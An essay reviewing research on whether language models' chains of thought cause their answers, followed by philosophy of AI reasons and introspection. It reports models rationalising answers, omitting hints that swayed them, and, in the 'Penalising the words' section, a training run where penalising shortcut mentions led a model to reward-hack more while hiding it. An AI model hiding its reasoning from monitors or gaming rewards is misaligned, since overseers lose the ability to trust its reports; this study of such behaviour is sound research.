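Corrupting a model's written reasoning is an imperfect test of whether that reasoning causes its answer, since the model may correct the error. If an accountant corrects a wrong figure in her notes and arrives at the right total, we can't conclude that she wasn't using her notes just because the wrong figure didn't change the total.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked at what models do with such errors. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

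| Task | Usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. Two people independently classified 500 cases and agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error. It was much harder to judge whether the model had ignored the error or corrected it. Another AI model did most of the classifying. Among the cases in which the error was not followed, rewording the classifier's instructions moved the share labelled "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

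A test that looks only at final answers can't show whether a model ignored an altered step or corrected it. If the model ignored the step, its answer probably doesn't depend on it. But if the model writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", the altered step has affected what it writes, even though the answer stays the same.

The results also suggest that a model relies more on its written reasoning when a task is harder for it. The tasks used different kinds of error, which could explain part of the gap, so Jia and Mu also tested the same kind on easy and hard problems. Gemma followed altered numbers in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. This fits the contrast between GPT-4's addition and its multiplication. A model can ignore its working if it can get the answer directly from the question.

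Giving a model *correct* reasoning avoids the problem, because there are no errors to repair. When Bao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, its accuracy rose from 45% to 64% on multiplication and from 74% to 100% on school maths problems. On addition, its accuracy was 78% with its own working and 77% with perfect working, so it got almost a quarter of the sums wrong even when the correct digits were already written out. This is better evidence of reasoning that doesn't affect the answer than GPT-4's result on addition, since GPT-4 got nearly every sum right and may have been correcting the planted errors.

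### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

If a model gets its answer straight from the question, there may be signs of the answer inside the model before it writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues looked for such signs in five small models that answered yes-or-no questions. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. At each token, a model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, and averaged them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then subtracted one average from the other:

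*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A "yes" was more likely the more closely the activations for a new question pointed in this direction.

One can test the method by taking a question that the model answered "yes" and another that it answered "no", and checking whether the "yes" question has the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. The method succeeded at least 98.8% of the time with every model for anachronisms and questions about acceptable social behaviour, and between 69% and 88% of the time for logic puzzles. Writing out the reasoning helped most on the logic puzzles, so the models probably worked out more of the answer to those while they were writing.

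Cox and colleagues also intervened on the activations, because predicting an answer does not show that it is already settled, just as predicting a button press from a brain scan does not show that the press is settled. They added multiples of *w* to push the model towards the opposite answer, and this changed answers much more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. In one case, the push led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then give the answer that this false claim supported.

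Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the answer was fixed in advance. The researchers found the direction *w* in activations from before the reasoning, but they kept pushing at every token of the reasoning and the answer. In the Messi case, the push may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, and the reasoning would then be one of the causes. In other cases the reasoning remained correct and the answer contradicted it, but there the push may have acted on the answer directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the altered responses were confused. In a sample of 200, an AI model judged that 108 both contained false claims and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

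In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with three dots, and the models rarely changed their answers. On the anachronism task, between 2% and 14% of answers changed, compared with between 52% and 78% when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning. The models didn't need written reasoning to spot an anachronism, but misleading reasoning could still lead them to a wrong answer. So reasoning that a model doesn't need may still be one of the causes of its answer, just as Billy's sister gets him to work even if his brother would otherwise have driven him.

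None of these five models was a reasoning model. Cox and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They could predict its answers well only on the anachronism task, and pushing its activations had a negligible effect on every task. They suggest that reasoning models mostly work out their answers in the chain of thought.

### After the commitment boundary

An answer that forms during the reasoning could still be settled long before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where this happens in three reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence at which confidence increases most from the previous sentence.

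In gpt-oss-20b, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so a single sentence usually had by far the greatest effect. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the task. In a Google model, gemma-4-26B, it often came after only 13% to 23%. After the boundary, the models often kept rechecking their work and expressing doubts, but if the researchers stopped them, they gave the same answer as before. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal.

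They tested this with gpt-oss-20b on problems from a mathematics competition, changing some of the numbers in the text by 1 to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%.

The later steps matter less, but "epiphenomenal" is too strong, because corrupting half the numbers in these steps changed 28% of the answers. The steps seem more like checking a sum, which usually leaves the total as it was but would change it if the check turned up a mistake. Cutting the reasoning short shows that the later steps did not change the answer, and corrupting them shows that they could have.

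The 28% is also an imperfect measure. The later text may repeat the answer, in which case changing the numbers there could alter the answer that the model then copies. The comparison with earlier steps is also uneven. When the researchers corrupted the earlier steps, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover, but they left the earlier steps intact when they corrupted the later ones.

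Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later steps are useless. They studied only problems that a model got wrong without reasoning, and measured only the answer it gave when they forced it to stop. The later steps might still affect how confident the model is, or how it handles the next question. They also built a detector that stopped the reasoning at about the boundary, which reduced accuracy on one set of logic puzzles from 97% to 86%. Some of that loss may have come from the detector stopping too early.

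### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can cause an answer and still give a misleading account of where the answer came from. Researchers call the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer "faithfulness". Reasoning can be unfaithful because it has no effect on the answer, or because it omits something that influenced the answer.

Researchers often test for omissions in a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. When Yanda Chen and colleagues did this with reasoning models in 2025, the models often acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time, according to Cox and colleagues' review of earlier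 work.

The written reasoning could still have caused the answer, although this result is sometimes taken as evidence that it didn't. The hint could have made one line of argument more likely, and that argument could then have led to the answer. Similarly, Professor Moody's stated reason for a low mark is one of the mark's causes, even though it leaves out the bad mood that also contributed.

Idle reasoning and unfaithful reasoning may tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already leaned strongly towards that answer, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when they leaned only weakly. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found that answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain, with correlations between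 0.33 and 0.80. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to correctness, so a correct answer is not good evidence that the model reached it in the way it described.

Hint experiments detect only the influence researchers planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for influences nobody had planted. They used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

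In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200, and in the example given, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no", wrongly, 126 times out of 200. In the example given for this question, it reasoned that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything. Either argument might seem acceptable by itself, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and that the arguments changed to fit.

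Arcuschin and colleagues found such contradictions in 13.49% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They counted a pair only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, so their figures exclude milder biases and any bias that never led to a contradiction.

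They accept that they haven't settled the direction of causation. Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which might then produce the answer. The reasoning would then be a real cause, though an inconsistent one. But they found that the leaning was partly detectable in the model's activations before the reasoning began. Models also sometimes kept the facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, always in a way that favoured the same answer. These findings make rationalisation the likelier explanation, but as with Cox and colleagues' predictions, an early leaning could also influence the answer through the text.

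Models that behave in much the same way can omit different things from their chains of thought. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to be faithful to a source text, and some of them overrode it. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and didn't mention the override. A reader of Claude's reasoning can at least see that something other than the source influenced the output, but can't determine from the text alone whether the worry about misinformation was the cause or only an excuse.

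Omissions also occur in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual experiments to test explanations of models' behaviour. Some chains of thought gave the wrong cause. Others contained no false claims but left out important parts of the decision, so nobody could have used them to predict what the model would do.

### Penalising the words

Training can also change what a model mentions without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The training penalised shortcuts (ways of earning a reward without properly doing the task), and the penalty also affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

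Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably removed the words.

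Penalising the model for writing about shortcuts didn't make it take fewer of them, so at least some shortcuts didn't depend on its mentioning them. The mentions may still have had an effect before the training, because the model may have learned another way to reach the same solutions. At the end, it still mentioned nearly 64% of its shortcuts, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could have taken those without writing about them.

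## Can AI systems act for reasons and report them?

Changing a model's written reasoning often changes its answer, so the text can be one of the answer's causes. But being a cause isn't enough for the text to state the model's reason. Davidson's climber loosened his hold because he wanted to be rid of the weight, but he didn't do it in order to be rid of it. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) gives a more everyday example. Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him. He believes that she is very wealthy and that favouritism doesn't impress wealthy people, but the thought of her money makes him favour her anyway. His belief about her wealth causes his behaviour, but it isn't his reason, because he doesn't think her wealth counts in favour of what he does.

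Words in a chain of thought could work like Richard's belief. For example, a wrong answer mentioned in passing might make a model more likely to repeat it, even though the mention doesn't support that answer. Philosophers disagree about what else a reason requires. Many require beliefs and desires, some require a speaker who can be held to what it says, and some theories of mind would also require consciousness.

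### A game board inside a model

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or described the board, but it learned to predict mostly legal moves. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use this experiment to argue that language models represent the world.

Li and colleagues trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that. Or the model might represent the board in activations that had no effect on its predictions, which would make the representation epiphenomenal.

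The researchers tested this by editing the activations so that, according to the probe, a square changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so its predictions depended on those activations. The model also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although the researchers had excluded those games from its training.

This is good evidence of something that works like a belief about the board, though it may not be a tidy one. Later research suggests that the model uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its next move, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this makes its behaviour look less psychological.

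A belief must also combine with a desire before it produces action. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A program that only predicts Othello moves has no obvious desires. AI agents that write software are better candidates, because they break a task into parts, run tests, and change the plan when something fails. Researchers also found evidence of smaller-scale planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which activated possible rhyme words before it wrote the line of verse leading up to them.

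Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models have desires. An AI agent gets its goals from a user's instructions and typically starts each session with no memory of the last, but these facts don't seem to settle whether it acts for reasons. A courier who delivers a parcel because her employer told her to is acting for a reason, and so is a man with severe amnesia who opens a window because he is hot.

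Instability is a bigger problem, because if a slight rewording of a request makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say what the model was trying to achieve. One reply is that each conversation involves a new agent with its own goals. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe in order to achieve it. This second reply would need independent evidence, because almost any answer might please somebody.

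Experiments on animals suggest how to look for such support. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let rats press a lever for sugar solution, then used illness to make them averse to the solution. In Butterfill's simplified description, a rat that hadn't encountered the solution since its illness at first pressed the lever as eagerly as before. Once some solution arrived, the rat avoided it and stopped pressing. Butterfill infers that the rat had been pressing to get sugar and didn't yet know that it now disliked sugar. A researcher could similarly tell a software agent, halfway through a task, that nobody needs one of the features it is building. If the agent dropped only the steps that served that feature, this would be evidence that it had been taking those steps in order to build the feature.

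### Starting from the conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* for the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from its observable behaviour rather than its internal workings. When someone asks it for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that these abilities require others, since anything that answers questions must understand them, and anything that understands must have beliefs, knowledge, goals and the ability to act on them.

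Cappelen and Dever think many sceptics rely on a bad inference. Even if a language model is a system for predicting text, it doesn't follow that it is only that, any more than Michael Jordan is only a basketball player. Millière and Buckner (2026) make a similar point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* about what they call the redescription fallacy. The task on which developers first train a model doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. Strange mistakes don't show that a model has no mind, either. Cappelen and Dever point out that small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

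These replies defeat some arguments against AI minds, but the positive argument depends on what "answers the question" means. In a thin sense, a system answers a question if it produces a suitable response, and ChatGPT clearly does this. In a richer sense, answering means responding because one has understood the question. Only the richer sense implies beliefs and goals, and the sceptic doubts that ChatGPT answers questions in that sense.

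Ned Block's thought experiment shows why the difference matters. He imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a huge table of stored replies. To someone talking to it, this machine would seem to understand. Millière and Buckner explain that language models are different because they produce text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. We learn this by comparing outputs with training data and studying how the models work, not by talking to them. Cappelen and Dever could reply, correctly, that we credit other people with beliefs without examining their brains. But we already know that other people are built much as we are.

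Some critics say that talk of ChatGPT "understanding" is loose or a pretence. Cappelen and Dever respond that people who are speaking loosely usually retract or qualify their words when pressed, but that people talking about ChatGPT do not. At most, this shows that people mean what they say about ChatGPT.

### Standing by an answer

The philosopher Robert Brandom sees giving a reason as more like making a commitment than describing a mental state. Someone who says a policy is harmless becomes obliged to defend the claim, and to withdraw it if it conflicts with something else they have to accept. McGeer made a similar point about the responsibility Ana takes on when she tells her friend why she walks.

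Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to an answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested them by pushing the model to use more morally loaded terms and by telling it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. Muhammad concludes that people can use such explanations as tools in reasoning with one another, but that models are not yet clearly participants in that reasoning.

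One short answer from one model is very little evidence. A different prompt might well have produced a plain retraction, but that would not settle the matter either. If Ana breaks her word, her friend will trust her less. A model that starts afresh with each user has no reputation with that user to lose, though its developer has one.

Being answerable for a stated reason also doesn't make it a cause. A company's spokesperson can defend a decision to close a factory, answer objections and correct errors, and so commit the company to reasons that played no part in the decision. A model could likewise become excellent at Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons even if the reasons it gave didn't cause its behaviour.

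### Who did the wiring?

Dretske's account of Sophie the pigeon concerns the connection between what a state means and what it does. Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* how Dretske distinguished animals that learn from machines that people design.

Suppose a friend's garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This explains what triggers the door, but not why anyone connected the thermostat to it. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or thought it would be funny.

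Engineers use such strips in thermostats because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. But an engineer who wrongly believed that a strip responded to temperature would have wired it up in the same way. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain the wiring only through the engineer's beliefs. The meaning the strip has for the people who use it does not itself explain what the machine does.

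Dretske thought that we can't explain what thought is by tracing a machine's thoughts to its designer's. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, he compares a theory of mind to a recipe, and says that a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. Using the designer's thoughts to explain the machine's would be making "one person's candy out of another person's candy".

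Things are different for a rat that learns to press a lever for food when a light is on. As in Sophie's case, the brain state that indicates the light comes to cause the pressing because of what it indicates, and this happens whether or not anyone has beliefs about the rat's brain.

Training a language model seems closer to the rat than to the thermostat. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't decide what each connection will do. No one chose which of the Othello model's activations would represent a black square. Training adjusted the model's connections to reduce its errors, and certain activations came to affect its predictions because they occurred when a square was black. What those activations indicated therefore helps explain why they have those effects.

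Goldstein and Levinstein come close to this argument when they compare training to natural selection. They note that mutations are random, whereas training changes a model to reduce its errors, and they don't think the difference matters. But they are discussing theories of how states get their content, not whether that content explains behaviour. Saying that training meets Dretske's condition extends his theory to a case his rat example doesn't cover, and there are reasons to hesitate.

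A rat is hungry before anyone trains it, whereas a model wants nothing before training. Its developers decide what counts as success, so the designer's thoughts could become part of the recipe again. However, Sophie's trainer also decided which pecks to reward, and Dretske's theory does not treat her pecking as the trainer's behaviour. Sophie had her own use for the reward, which the model seems to lack.

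It is also unclear what training selected a model's states to track. A model predicts ordinary text well if it tracks what people write, whether or not they are right. So a state that seems to indicate that Paris is in France may have been selected because it indicates that people say so. This matters less when a program rewards a model for correct solutions to maths problems, because success then depends on what is true.

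Even if training qualifies, Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits conditioned learning much better than human thought. The account's difficulty with new beliefs, such as Ana's about walking and sleep, also arises when a fact first reaches a model in a user's message. Training may explain why the model responds to such messages in general, but it could not have connected that particular fact to any behaviour.

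### Carrying the one

A model that acted for reasons could still be wrong about them. Simple arithmetic provides a clear mismatch between what a model does and how it explains itself. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model, followed the steps from question to answer, and then checked some of those steps by intervening on the model itself.

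The researchers found two parallel processes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

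This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training data contained many explanations of carrying, but no descriptions of its own internal calculations. A model's calculations can be very different from textbook methods. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The model placed the numbers on a circle and added them by moving round it.

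Claude's explanation resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson attributed to people, who say what would plausibly produce such behaviour. It misdescribes how the model reached 95, but it is less clear whether it misstates a *reason*. The reason to answer "95" is that 36 and 59 make 95, and the model would have been right to say so. How it arrived at the sum is a matter of mechanism, and people have no insight into that either when they simply remember that 7 and 5 make 12. The question may also have been ambiguous, since people often ask "How did you do that?" because they want to be shown how to do it. The example is therefore strong evidence that a fluent explanation can be unconnected with the process it describes, but it provides little evidence about whether models can report what they give weight to.

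### Reporting learned weights

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether AI models can report what drives their choices. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose things such as flats, loans and holidays for imaginary people. Each person had a set of weights for the features of the options, so one might care a lot about natural light and hardly at all about quiet surroundings. The models saw only examples of choices, never the weights. The researchers then asked the models how much each feature had mattered.

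The researchers had chosen the weights at random, so a model could not report them accurately by guessing what people usually want. The reported weights still correlated at roughly 0.5 with the weights the models actually used. Training the models on correct reports for some choices raised the correlation to about 0.75 for other choices, including those where the models used weights they already had rather than weights the researchers had given them.

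People did better when Morris and colleagues asked them how they had chosen between homes, though the tasks differed too much for a strict comparison. Models can clearly give accurate reports that go beyond common sense, but a model doesn't need to consult its own decision-making to do so. The training examples might have taught it to choose in a certain way and, separately, that this imaginary person cares about light. The examples would then have caused both the choices and the report, and the report would be accurate without coming from the process it describes.

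### Planting a thought

To rule this out, a researcher has to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then told the model that he might add a pattern to its activations, added the recorded one during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

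In one example, the model replied that it noticed what seemed to be a thought about loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything on the subject, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best strength and position. In 100 trials without an added pattern, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked that adding a pattern did not simply make the model say yes to everything, by asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

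In another experiment, closer to the subject of reasons, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally, the model apologised and called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to its activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up an explanation for it. This is a little like choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. But it shows that the model's judgement about what it had meant depended on its earlier internal state as well as on whether the word suited the conversation.

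Follow-up studies suggest that this ability is real but limited. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the main test on large open-weight models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026). The models could often detect that something had happened to them but not identify the concept involved, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues found that open-weight models detected some of the added patterns without false alarms. The ability came from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Detection also improved considerably when the researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests, so a model's failure to report a state doesn't show that it has no access to it.

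An added pattern is an odd thing to detect because it doesn't come from the model's work on a task. Noticing something unusual may require a much simpler ability than knowing which of two considerations led to an answer. Even in the best result from Lindsey's main test, the model failed four times out of five.

### Does a model have to be conscious?

When a model correctly reports a planted concept, that concept was available for report, which is one part of access consciousness. Access consciousness also requires that a state can guide reasoning and action more widely. None of these experiments shows whether the model has conscious experience. A model could detect and name a change in its activations with no experience at all, or with an experience quite unlike what its words suggest.

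We can't find out whether a model has experiences by asking it. It has learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, and its developers have then trained it in how to talk about itself. It could therefore describe experiences convincingly whether or not it had any, and its denials are no more informative. Even an epiphenomenalist can infer another person's toothache from a groan, because the brain produces both and people's brains are similar. We can't yet make a similar inference about a model, because we don't know of any case in which a model's activations accompany an experience.

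Whether an AI system must have experiences to act for reasons depends on what beliefs are. Some philosophers hold that a state can be about something only because of its connection with experience. If they are right, a model without experiences has no beliefs, and so cannot act for reasons in Davidson's sense. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside and discuss those that explain representation in terms of physical processes. On most of these theories, a belief needs the right causes, structure or history, all of which a state could have without being felt.

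Butterfill argues that some purposive actions don't require any awareness of reasons. People who see that the last bus is about to leave may simply run, without knowing whether they are running to reach it in time or to make the driver see them and wait. Rats act purposively too, and probably never think about reasons. Explanations of this kind could in principle apply to a model, if it has purposes.

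Other actions happen partly because the agent sees something as a reason for them. Butterfill's example is Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. To understand why this is irrational, we have to consider what Tom himself thinks counts for and against it. For Butterfill, being aware of a reason means seeing how a consideration could justify an act, and being able to explain the act without having to reconstruct it as an outsider would, which is closer to access than to feeling. Suppose a software agent abandoned a step because it recognised that the step no longer served the task, and its report of this depended on that recognition. The agent would have much of what Butterfill asks for, whether or not it felt anything.
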